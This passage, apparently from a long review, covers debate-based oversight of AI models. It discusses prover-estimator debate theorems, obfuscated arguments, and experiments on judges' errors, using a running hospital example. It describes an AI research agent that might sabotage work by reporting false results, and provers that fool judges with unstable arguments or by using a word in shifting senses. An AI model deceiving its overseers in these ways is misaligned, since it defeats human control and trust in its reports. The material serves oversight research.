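When every step must succeed, lowering each step's reliability from 99% to 98% reduces the plan's chance of success by 22 percentage points. A judge can rarely tell 99% from 98%, so the judge may learn very little from an argument of this kind. The same reduction hardly changes the chance of success for the plan that can survive four failures.

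Backups seem to solve the problem only when failures are independent. If a step and its backup read the same mislabelled field, they will fail together. The debate passes down only the probability of a single subclaim, so it never tests the estimator's assumptions about how failures are connected. The estimator can therefore claim, without being caught, that every backup fails along with its step. The formal definition allows for joint failures for this reason.

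An earlier version of the paper defined stability by conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that one subclaim is true given the answers to others. This definition led to an error in the main theorem, which three of the paper's authors found and fixed. The definition above is the corrected one, published in July 2026.

Doubly-efficient debate needs a similar condition when human judgements vary. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assumed that a one-point shift in the probabilities of the judges' answers shifts the probability of the conclusion by less than *K* points. The number of human judgements the protocol needs grows with *K*², so fragile arguments require many judgements even when somebody has written them out in full.

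### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem applies to questions where either answer, if correct, has a proof that people could check given enough time. The prover splits each claim into *q* subclaims, over *d* rounds.

The theorem's *completeness* part protects honest provers. It assumes that the prover can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up, and that every split it might use is *ρ*-stable. Each assumption may fail on a small share *γ* of questions. Under these conditions, the prover has a strategy that earns at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on average in each debate, on all but a share 2*γ* of questions, however powerful the estimator is. In the pharmacist example, this minimum is 1/2³, or 0.125.

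*Soundness* limits what dishonest provers can earn. For any prover, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average reward to:

(share of questions answered correctly) / *ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*

The laboratory can make the extra amount *η* as small as it likes, but a smaller *η* requires a larger estimator. With the pharmacists' figures, a prover that is right 60% of the time earns at most 0.075 + *η*. This limit holds even if the arguments are unstable and neither side can answer the subclaims.

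The estimator must be able to consult the prover model, which is reasonable if they are copies of the same model. If the prover is a stronger model with abilities that the estimator can't use, the theorem doesn't apply. The size of the estimator also grows in proportion to 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims, because it has to consider every combination of answers to them. That factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and about 10³⁶ for 40, so a prover with a 40-step plan would have to split the plan into a few parts at a time.

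A further theorem combines the two guarantees for a *Stackelberg game*, in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then makes its best response. If the prover's strategy is nearly optimal, the prover will answer a fraction greater than 1 − 5*ε* of questions correctly. For 95% accuracy, *ε* is 1%. But the theorem holds only if each assumption fails on at most a fraction *ε*/*ρ*^(*d*+1) of questions, which is one in 800 with the pharmacists' figures.

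All this concerns averages over many questions, so it suits a laboratory better than a hospital deciding on one plan. In the Southside debate, a prover who said "too low" would earn a little 15 times out of 16. A hospital that ran the debate once and accepted the plan because the prover had earned something would usually be wrong. A laboratory that ran thousands of such debates would see that the prover earned nothing on average.

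### The good arguments that lose

At Northside, the hospital where no code has changed, the prover knows that its claim is true. It splits the codes into the same blocks as at Southside. All four blocks in each split must be clean, so *ρ* is 4, but the weights are set for a *ρ* of 2.

A dishonest estimator can therefore copy the estimates from Southside. It says that exactly one code has changed and consistently gives each block 75% and each smaller block 93.75%. The pharmacist finds the last block clean, as any other block would have been, and the prover earns 0.0625, half what it would earn with an honest estimator. The prover could get 0.125 by agreeing that a code had changed, so in training it would learn to give up a true claim.

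The hospital could allow for a *ρ* of 4 instead. No split into four can be less stable than that, so honest provers would always have a guaranteed reward, but it would drop from 1/8 to 1/64. In a debate with five rounds of splitting and 1,024 final claims, it would drop from 1/64 to 1/4,096. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs about *ρ*^*d* debates to get a useful signal. With five rounds, that means 32 debates for a *ρ* of 2 and 1,024 for a *ρ* of 4. At 1,024 debates, the protocol does no better than sending the judge to a random final claim each time.

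They would rather keep *ρ* low and reject unstable arguments, since the protocol can't distinguish true ones from false ones. They also think people should distrust any conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements. The prover needs only one stable argument, which training should teach it to look for.

This might even improve the plans. The prover at Southside could stop insisting that no code has changed and have the sixteen pharmacists compare the products as well as the doses. The pharmacists would then find the reused code before anybody took the wrong tablet, and the argument that they will finish in time is stable. But the extra checks take staff time, and the hospital at Northside would be doing them only because its sound argument was unstable.

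The rule is much less attractive if most worthwhile plans have no stable argument. Many plans work only if every step does, and sometimes a step has no affordable backup. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 plans are good but only 280 of the good ones have a stable argument. Even if training went perfectly, the protocol would reject 420 good plans along with the 300 bad ones. Accepting every plan would be better unless a false acceptance was at least 1.4 times as bad as a false rejection.

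Barnes raised a related objection in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post announcing the protocol. She praised the formal work but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A protocol can always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but she had always seen the problem as how to recognise the honest arguments among them. Another comment pointed out that the stability condition, as it then stood, excluded any argument in which errors can add up, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct.

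Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that every question falls into one of two groups. Some depend on exact reasoning, which the debaters could write in a formal language such as Lean for a computer to check. The rest depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence, where stable arguments are more likely. If a hospital's old catalogues were digital, a program could find any reused code, and the debate could be limited to questions such as whether the pharmacists are ready. A claim that required 40 uncertain human judgements to all be right would still fit neither group.

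### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that for every question debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits of a debate the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. For a question a million bits long, the judge would read about 20 bits.

The method is close to doubly-efficient debate. One debater writes out every step of a calculation, and the other identifies a wrong step by its number. If there are 1,024 steps, the number takes ten bits to write, and the judge reads three more bits to check the step, for a total of thirteen. Letting the judge choose bits to read at random wouldn't reduce that total by much.

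So reading time wouldn't be the obstacle at Southside, even with 1,024 blocks of codes. Ten bits are enough to identify the bad block, but the critic doesn't know which one it is. The proofs assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the error, and the researchers list debaters with realistic limits as an open problem. Their result suggests that debate takes less work for the judge, but it doesn't make obfuscated arguments any easier to refute.

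### Teaching the game to language models

The theorems show which strategies would do best, but a laboratory needs models that learn those strategies. The small Llama models that Guan and Hou trained barely learned the game.

Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer to a multiple-choice question about a long passage was correct. The prover and estimator started as copies of the same model. Stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge and decided the final subclaims by majority vote. Guan and Hou updated the estimator in every iteration and the prover only in every fifth, following the theory that the estimator should have time to adapt to the prover.

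The estimator was trained to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability for a claim and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false). An estimator that always gives 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores 0. The score fluctuated throughout training without steadily improving. In a sample debate, the estimates were close to 50% at every level, even though the estimator was given the passage.

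The prover's average reward was mostly negative or close to zero. Its measured distance from the original model barely changed, so it would probably have behaved much the same without training. Larger models did no better, and the largest, with eight billion parameters, took four days to complete 120 iterations.

Guan and Hou call the underlying problem a mismatch between incentives and optimization. The rewards may favour honesty once both models play well, but nothing guided the models towards playing well. The prover's subclaims were often incoherent, so the judging models' verdicts on them were noisy. The estimator therefore had poor feedback, and its errors followed no pattern that the prover could learn to exploit.

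The flat training curves suggest that the prover hardly changed, although Guan and Hou's abstract describes the models as settling into degenerate strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses. Guan and Hou also argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure, but they trained only small models on short debates, and they list both as limitations. Their estimator also learned to match the judging models' verdicts instead of minimizing the prover's reward, so the experiment didn't quite match the game described in the theorems.

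They don't think the result refutes prover-estimator debate. They suggest first making the final verdicts reliable, then training the estimator alone on well-formed subclaims, then training both models together, and finally running tests with hidden flaws. Until someone completes these steps, only theory supports the claim that training will lead provers to stable arguments.

### What a safety case would need

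The safety-case sketch by Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute depends on a protocol of this kind. The sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. One of its key assumptions is that debaters can't win with obfuscated arguments.

The sketch compares a real debate with an imaginary one in which a judge examines every possible argument and counterargument. The real debate is supposed to reach nearly the same answers with a tiny fraction of the work. Obfuscation is the main way this could fail, because the real debate might miss a hidden flaw that the imaginary one would expose. Buhl and colleagues expected prover-estimator debate, which was still unpublished, to prevent this, and said a finished safety case should include a proof. The error in the first version of the theorem suggests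 such a proof would need careful checking before anyone relied on it.

They also need the answers to stay the same when probabilities change slightly. They left the box for evidence in their diagram blank. They argue that safety may not depend on this stability, since prover-estimator debate gives no answer when an argument is unstable, but they accept that the protocol wouldn't be very useful if this happened on many of the relevant questions. Giving no answer is also safer for a research agent, whose company can usually wait, than for a hospital whose old database causes dosing errors every month.

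Another weakness is that the prover might use a word in different senses in different subclaims. It could say that pharmacists have "checked" every dose, meaning in one place that they compared the figures and in another that they counted the records. The judge may never notice, because it sees only the final subclaim. Cross-examination prevents this, but Buhl and colleagues note that prover-estimator debate lacks it. The current rules give some protection by making the prover supply its evidence in the last round without seeing the rest of the debate.

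The sketch adds a stricter test for the agent's finished research papers. A version of the model trained as a checker debates each paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. Suppose 90% of sound papers and 20% of false ones pass a single debate. If the results were independent, only 35% of the sound papers and about one in ten million of the false ones would pass ten debates. But if a false paper passed the first debate because neither debater could find its flaw, they would probably miss it in the next nine too. The company would then have rejected most of its sound papers and gained much less protection than the calculation suggests.

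## Which way judges err when it is measured

Few experiments report false acceptances and false rejections separately. In those that do, judges err towards accepting bad answers when nobody gains from attacking them, and towards rejecting good ones when a critic's reward depends on rejection. The judge's own habits also matter, sometimes more than the critic.

### A critic who is free to agree

The most detailed figures come from Elasky and colleagues. In their experiment, a strong model wrote a solution, and the same model, acting as critic, was free to agree or disagree with it and gave its reasons. Both sides then made further speeches, and a weaker model from the same family decided whether the solution was correct.

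The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. The judge saw the whole problem and answer, so the critic had no private information to reveal.

For comparison, the judge also heard the proposer defend its own solution with no critic present. This setup, called *open consultancy*, is a fairer test than making a consultant argue for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

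The researchers scored judges with *macro-F1*, the average of a score for correct solutions and a score for wrong ones. The score for correct solutions is twice the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, divided by the number of correct solutions plus the total number of acceptances. The score for wrong solutions uses the same formula, with wrong solutions in place of correct ones and rejections in place of acceptances. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge who accepts everything is 60.8% accurate but gets a macro-F1 of 0.378.

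| Task | Debaters | Judge | Score, proposer alone | Score, with critic | Judge checked, proposer alone | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Code** | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.692 | 0.833 | 99% | 98% |
| **Puzzles** | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.766 | 0.906 | 88% | 91% |
| **Puzzles** | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 100% | 100% |
| **Code** | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.777 | 0.791 | 82% | 31% |
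| **Code** | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.741 | 0.739 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairings, where false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and false rejections stayed roughly flat. It made no clear difference in the last two, where the experiment could have missed an effect of three to five points.

Those drops sound modest because they appear to be shares of all verdicts, including verdicts on correct solutions. For the first Qwen pairing, the published scores and acceptance rates are enough to work out roughly what happened to every 1,000 programs:

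| | Proposer alone | With critic |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct, accepted** | 702 | 703 |
| **Correct, rejected (false rejection)** | 35 | 34 |
| **Wrong, accepted (false acceptance)** | 162 | 87 |
| **Wrong, rejected** | 101 | 176 |

Without a critic, the judge accepted about 62% of the wrong programs, and 19% of the programs it accepted were wrong. With a critic, those figures were 33% and 11%, but the judge still made about two and a half times as many false acceptances as false rejections.

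The critics' mistakes help explain this. They mostly erred by endorsing wrong answers, especially on the puzzles, and seldom invented objections to right ones, so a judge who copied them would rarely reject a good solution. Wells and colleagues' critic, which earned its reward through rejections, learned to attack everything, and false rejections rose. But that critic had also been trained, while Elasky and colleagues' had not, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of training.

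### Where the judge starts from

The same kind of critic can push different judges in opposite directions. Elasky and colleagues compared verdicts on the bare answer with verdicts on the answer plus the critic's opening statement. These are the changes in how often the judge accepted:

| Judge | Change for correct answers | Change for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5-35B** | +1.8 points | −35.0 points |
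| **Gemini 3 Flash** | +12.3 points | −20.5 points |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | +33.3 points | +8.5 points |
| **gpt-oss-20B** | +0.9 points | +4.5 points |
| **Qwen3-4B** | +3.4 points | −0.6 points |

The Qwen3.5 and Gemini judges started out too trusting, and the critic mostly made them reject wrong answers. Opus 4.5, which could solve only 29% of the puzzles itself, started out too suspicious and often rejected correct answers from the stronger model. The critic's agreement persuaded it to accept many more correct answers and a few more wrong ones.

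Suppose a hospital's AI judge tends to reject 40-step plans because it can't follow them. A critic could prevent a false rejection by saying "I checked step 23 and it reads the flag", but only if the critic is allowed to defend plans as well as attack them.

A judge can also invent a false criticism itself. In some of the programming debates, the Qwen judge accepted a correct program after the opening statements, when both debaters supported it, and then rejected it after the full debate. It tended to make up counterexamples, often making arithmetic mistakes as it worked through them, and trust them over both debaters.

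Elasky and colleagues suspected that the judge's instructions were contributing to its errors. The instructions told it to work through an example, to treat the proposer's defence as biased, to demand a concrete failing input before rejecting, and to lean towards acceptance when in doubt. Removing all four raised the judge's score from 0.692 to 0.774 when only the proposer argued, and hardly changed it when there was also a critic. They concluded that the sceptical instructions had led a small judge to overrule correct proposers.

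That can't be the whole explanation. The judge was falsely rejecting only about 35 programs in every 1,000, and eliminating all of these errors would have raised its score to about 0.73. Most of the improvement must have come from fewer false acceptances, even though two of the four instructions favoured acceptance. It is hard to predict from a prompt's wording which error the prompt will cause.

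Using a better judge had a similar effect to simplifying the judge's instructions. With Qwen3.5-122B as the judge, the score rose to 0.805 without a critic and stayed at about 0.84 with one. The critic added 3 points instead of 14 because the judge could now find most of the errors itself.

### Judges who check and judges who copy

Elasky and colleagues found that for criticism to help, the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge must treat what the critic says as a claim to check. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic and judge were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong, so the judge had little to gain by listening.

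Those judges also checked less often once a critic had spoken. In the sampled cases where gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it did some of its own checking 82% of the time without a critic, 31% with one, and 16% with only the critic's opening statement. When it heard a critic and didn't check, it summarized what the debaters had said and picked a side.

The researchers calculated the high rates for the other judges only from verdicts that turned out to be correct, so the rates don't show how carefully a judge checked when it went wrong. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a post about the same experiments, reports the programming judges' results separately for cases where the critic was right and cases where it was wrong. For Qwen3.5-35B, recall (the share of cases of a given kind that a judge identifies) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466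 when it was wrong. Some of the drop occurs because critics go wrong more often on hard problems. Even so, Elasky and colleagues thought the judge was probably accepting the critic's claims without checking them much of the time.

This is a serious weakness when a plan has a hidden flaw. If the hospital's critic misses the dropped flag and endorses step 23, a judge that copies the critic will accept the plan more confidently than if it had heard no critic.

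Further argument didn't fix the problem. In the successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals in 94 to 99% of cases. Adding a second proposer that wrote and defended its own solution made no detectable difference to the stronger programming judge and lowered the weaker one's score by nearly six points. A single independent check was enough to produce the benefit.

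The post adds three pairings on competition mathematics, two of which improved with a critic, bringing the total to five out of eight. But whether a critic helps depends on the baseline. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.682 when the proposer defended its solution, 0.746 in a full debate, and 0.750 when it only read the solution, so for this judge the debate did little more than undo the harm done by the proposer's defence. According to Elasky and colleagues' reading of the transcripts, hearing one side at length made judges agree with wrong answers much more often.

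A commenter objected that a critic who may agree isn't really debating, and called the set-up a "scaffolded grader". Elasky and colleagues accepted that the set-up isn't adversarial and described a reward they might use for training. If the two sides disagree, one gains and the other loses. If they agree, both get nothing when the answer is right and both lose when it is wrong.

Suppose each gain or loss is one point. If the critic agrees with a flawed plan, it is certain to lose a point, so it should object even if the judge will probably accept the plan. If it agrees with a sound plan, it gains nothing, while a false objection gains a point if the judge rejects the plan and loses one otherwise. The critic then gains on average by lying whenever the judge would believe it more than half the time. This reward would discourage false objections before a fairly good judge, but not before one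 who is easily fooled. It also works only on plans already known to be sound or flawed.

### People who know that the model is usually right

Human judges may lean towards acceptance before they hear any argument. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested people who knew that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Anyone deciding whether to carry out a capable model's plan is in much the same position.

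In the first of two experiments, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions. The topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants guessed an answer, talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5's initial answer was right on exactly three of each person's four.

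Participants were right 55% of the time at first and 71% after the conversation. Accepting the model's initial answer every time would have made them right 75% of the time. They moved towards the model less when it was wrong. The average shift would have raised the confidence of someone who started at 50% in the model's answer to about 82% when it was right and 69% when it was wrong.

Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, a little like a one-round debate. This made them less willing to follow the model and more accurate on the questions it got wrong, but the researchers hadn't planned the analysis that found this gain in accuracy. Their overall accuracy, 73% against 69% for the others, wasn't reliably better, and the probabilities they gave were less accurate.

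The second experiment gave people much more opportunity to check GPT-4's answers. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar topics. For each one, they read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was again right three times out of four, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also got a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research.

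The guided group was right 73% of the time and the other group 74%. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested research questions likely to be useful. Participants in both groups became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. In the second wave of the study, a $15 bonus for each correct answer didn't prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims.

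Ten other people did the research without seeing the model's answers and were also right 73% of the time. Two of them did better than all 106 people who had seen the answers, and two others did worse than nearly all of the 106. A group this small can't show that the model's answers did harm, but it shows that careful people could find information that most participants missed.

A wrong answer can contain many true claims. In the flawed version of the hospital's plan, the records arrive, the dose figures match and the wards have printed lists. An administrator who confirms these facts will feel reassured, but they are also true of the sound version, so they can't show whether the plan is flawed.

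Some deference is reasonable, however, and becomes more so as models improve. If critics make an objection against 20% of bad plans and 1% of good ones, as in the earlier example, it should lower a judge's confidence in a plan from 95% only to 49%, or from 99% only to 83%. When a model almost always proposes good plans, a rational judge that cannot check the objection for itself may therefore accept a rare bad plan even after a critic has correctly pointed out the flaw.

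Recchia and colleagues didn't test a full debate, and their questions had only two possible answers. They wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published test in which an oversight method helped human judges more than open consultancy did with a modern frontier model.

### Models that abandon correct answers

Criticism can push models the other way, toward giving up correct answers. In *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026), a model answered a question, and an auditor model that didn't know the right answer criticized its reasoning. The first model could then revise its answer. If it gave up a correct answer, this resembled a judge's false rejection, except that the proposer decided whether to accept the criticism.

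How often models changed a correct answer to a wrong one depended heavily on the type of question. The rate was about 2% on school-level mathematics problems with a misleading hint, and about 30% on questions about cause and effect, such as whether a correlation showed that a policy had worked or whether something else explained it. Arguments about a plan's consequences are closer to the second kind. A model can check a sum of prices by adding them again, but it may have no equally reliable way to check its judgment that a policy is effective.

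One cause was that judges set too high a standard of proof. GPT-3.5 correctly judged a claim to be valid, but withdrew its answer after the auditor warned of weak evidence, because it couldn't be completely certain. Wells and colleagues' critic got the same result from its judge by objecting that solutions weren't full proofs.

The auditor also misdiagnosed problems. It was right 86% of the time when it said that an argument suffered from confounding, where a third factor explains a correlation, but less than 15% of the time when it named a feedback loop. A critic can be right that something is wrong but misidentify the problem, leading the proposer to repair the wrong step.

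Chang and Geng then had two models grade the same 1,000 causal cases, to see whether the result depended on the grader. This is how often each model gave up a correct answer under criticism, according to each:

| Model that answered | GPT-4o as grader | GPT-5.2 as grader |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 23.4% | 12.7% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 19.6% | 17.2% |
| **GPT-4o** | 27.7% | 34.8% |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 17.1% | 33.3% |
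| **GPT-3.5** | 30.6% | 50.8% |

Criticism gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a net gain of 30 correct answers when GPT-4o did the grading, but a net loss of 11 when GPT-5.2 graded the same responses, so the difference comes entirely from the graders. Chang and Geng conclude that a weak grader can hide how readily a model gives in. But Llama looked better under the stronger grader, so weak graders don't always err in a model's favor. This is another reason for a hospital to test its critic on old plans with known outcomes instead of asking another model to judge it.

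The effect of tone was inconsistent too. On the causal questions, an authoritative auditor made four of the five models abandon more correct answers than a polite one did. On mathematics, the models abandoned 88 correct answers with the polite auditor and 32 with the authoritative one. But the examples suggest that the auditors differed in more than tone. The authoritative auditor pointed to a contradiction in the working, whereas the polite one asked whether the misleading hint might be right. In one case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that a house would cost $9,500 more than the buyer's budget. After a polite question about the hint, it invented an extra fee to reach $11,403.

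All these models are old as of October 2026, and newer ones may be less likely to give in when challenged. Even so, the models' much greater weakness on causal questions is a reason not to assume that results from mathematics apply to plans.

### Two experimental designs, one with a planted flaw

The hospital's two plans differ only at step 23. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) built 1,858 pairs of proposals in much the same way for *Tampered ML*. Each pair describes a machine-learning experiment in two versions, one faithful to a published paper and the other with one change that undermines the experiment. A typical proposal has about 1,050 words, and a typical change affects about 2% of them.

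A model read both versions, with no debate, and chose the one it judged sounder, then chose again with the order reversed. It scored only if it was right both times, so guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%, and Claude Fable 5 did about equally well. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43%, although 66% of its individual choices were right.

When models were right in only one order, they had usually read the sound version first. Their correct answers in those cases weren't simply guesses, since Opus 4.6's explanation identified the planted flaw 92% of the time. In one pair, the flawed design left certain failures out of the results. A model called this a red flag when it read the sound design first, but praised it for isolating the effect of interest when it read the flawed design first.

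A hospital normally has one plan to judge, with no near-identical version to compare it with. So Ebadian and colleagues had models rate each proposal separately from 0 to 100, and counted how often the sound version got the higher rating. Guessing would score 50% on this measure. Every model scored 4 to 19 points lower than when it compared the two versions side by side. Opus 5 was still the best, at 68.8%.

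The models often noticed the planted flaw and then excused it. They preferred a design because it was more detailed, followed common practice or included a plausible reason for the bad decision. One model defended a leak of information into an experiment by pointing out that the proposal had disclosed it. A judge could approve a flawed hospital plan in the same way if it came with a confident, detailed explanation that step 23 copies every dose unchanged to preserve the original data.

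These results don't separate false acceptance from false rejection, because a model that picks the flawed design has also passed over the sound one, and a rating has no threshold for acceptance. The excuses do show how a judge can accept a flawed plan even after seeing the flaw. In other cases, models criticized both versions but didn't recognise which problem was decisive, a mistake that could lead them to reject a sound plan as easily as to accept a flawed one.

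Ebadian and colleagues also tried giving two of the models more help on 896 difficult pairs. Telling them that one design contained a flaw improved their choices, and naming the type of flaw improved them further. Separate reviews of each design, which sorted its problems by severity but didn't hint that anyone had planted one, also improved their choices. This is encouraging for debate, since a critic could supply such a review. But a critic who always claims that there is a flaw gives the judge much less information than an experimenter who truthfully says there is one.

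People with graduate training in machine learning checked a sample of the pairs, with the changed words highlighted and the intended flaw explained. Their answers imply that about 86% of the planted flaws were real and serious. In most of the other cases, they agreed that the method had changed but thought the new version was a reasonable alternative, or that the seriousness of the change depended on something the proposal didn't mention. For some plans, experts may agree about every fact and still disagree about whether a flaw is fatal.

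### The studies side by side

The studies below differ in their tasks, models, training and critic incentives, so the errors can't be attributed to the critic's incentive alone. Arcadia Alignment's Lean proofs are an exception to the general pattern, because the proposer's replies led to false acceptances even when the critic was instructed never to concede.

| Study | What the judge assessed | Critic's incentive | Main error | Likely cause |
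|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Elasky and colleagues** | Programs and logic puzzles | None; free to agree | False acceptance, less often with a critic | Critics missed flaws and judges followed them |
| **Wells and colleagues** | Mathematics solutions | Reward for rejection | False rejection | Harsh or last-minute attacks on a weak judge |
| **Kenton and colleagues** | Mathematics solutions | Reward for rejection | False rejection without a word limit; false acceptance without a critic | The judge favoured long critiques; unopposed proposers learned to fool it |
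| **Arcadia Alignment** | Lean proofs | Instructions never to concede | False acceptance after replies | The judge couldn't assess the proposer's answers |
| **Michael and colleagues** | Rival answers about stories | To win for the other answer | Choosing the wrong answer | Honest debaters left out important evidence |
| **Recchia and colleagues** | A model's answers on law, medicine and Lojban | No critic | False acceptance | People trusted a model that was usually right |
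| **Chang and Geng** | A model's own answers, after criticism | None; instructions to check the reasoning | Abandoning correct answers, at rates that depended on the grader | Causal claims were hard to recheck, and some criticism was mistaken |
| **Ebadian and colleagues** | Pairs of experimental designs | No critic | Choosing the flawed design | Models excused flaws that came with detail or a plausible reason |
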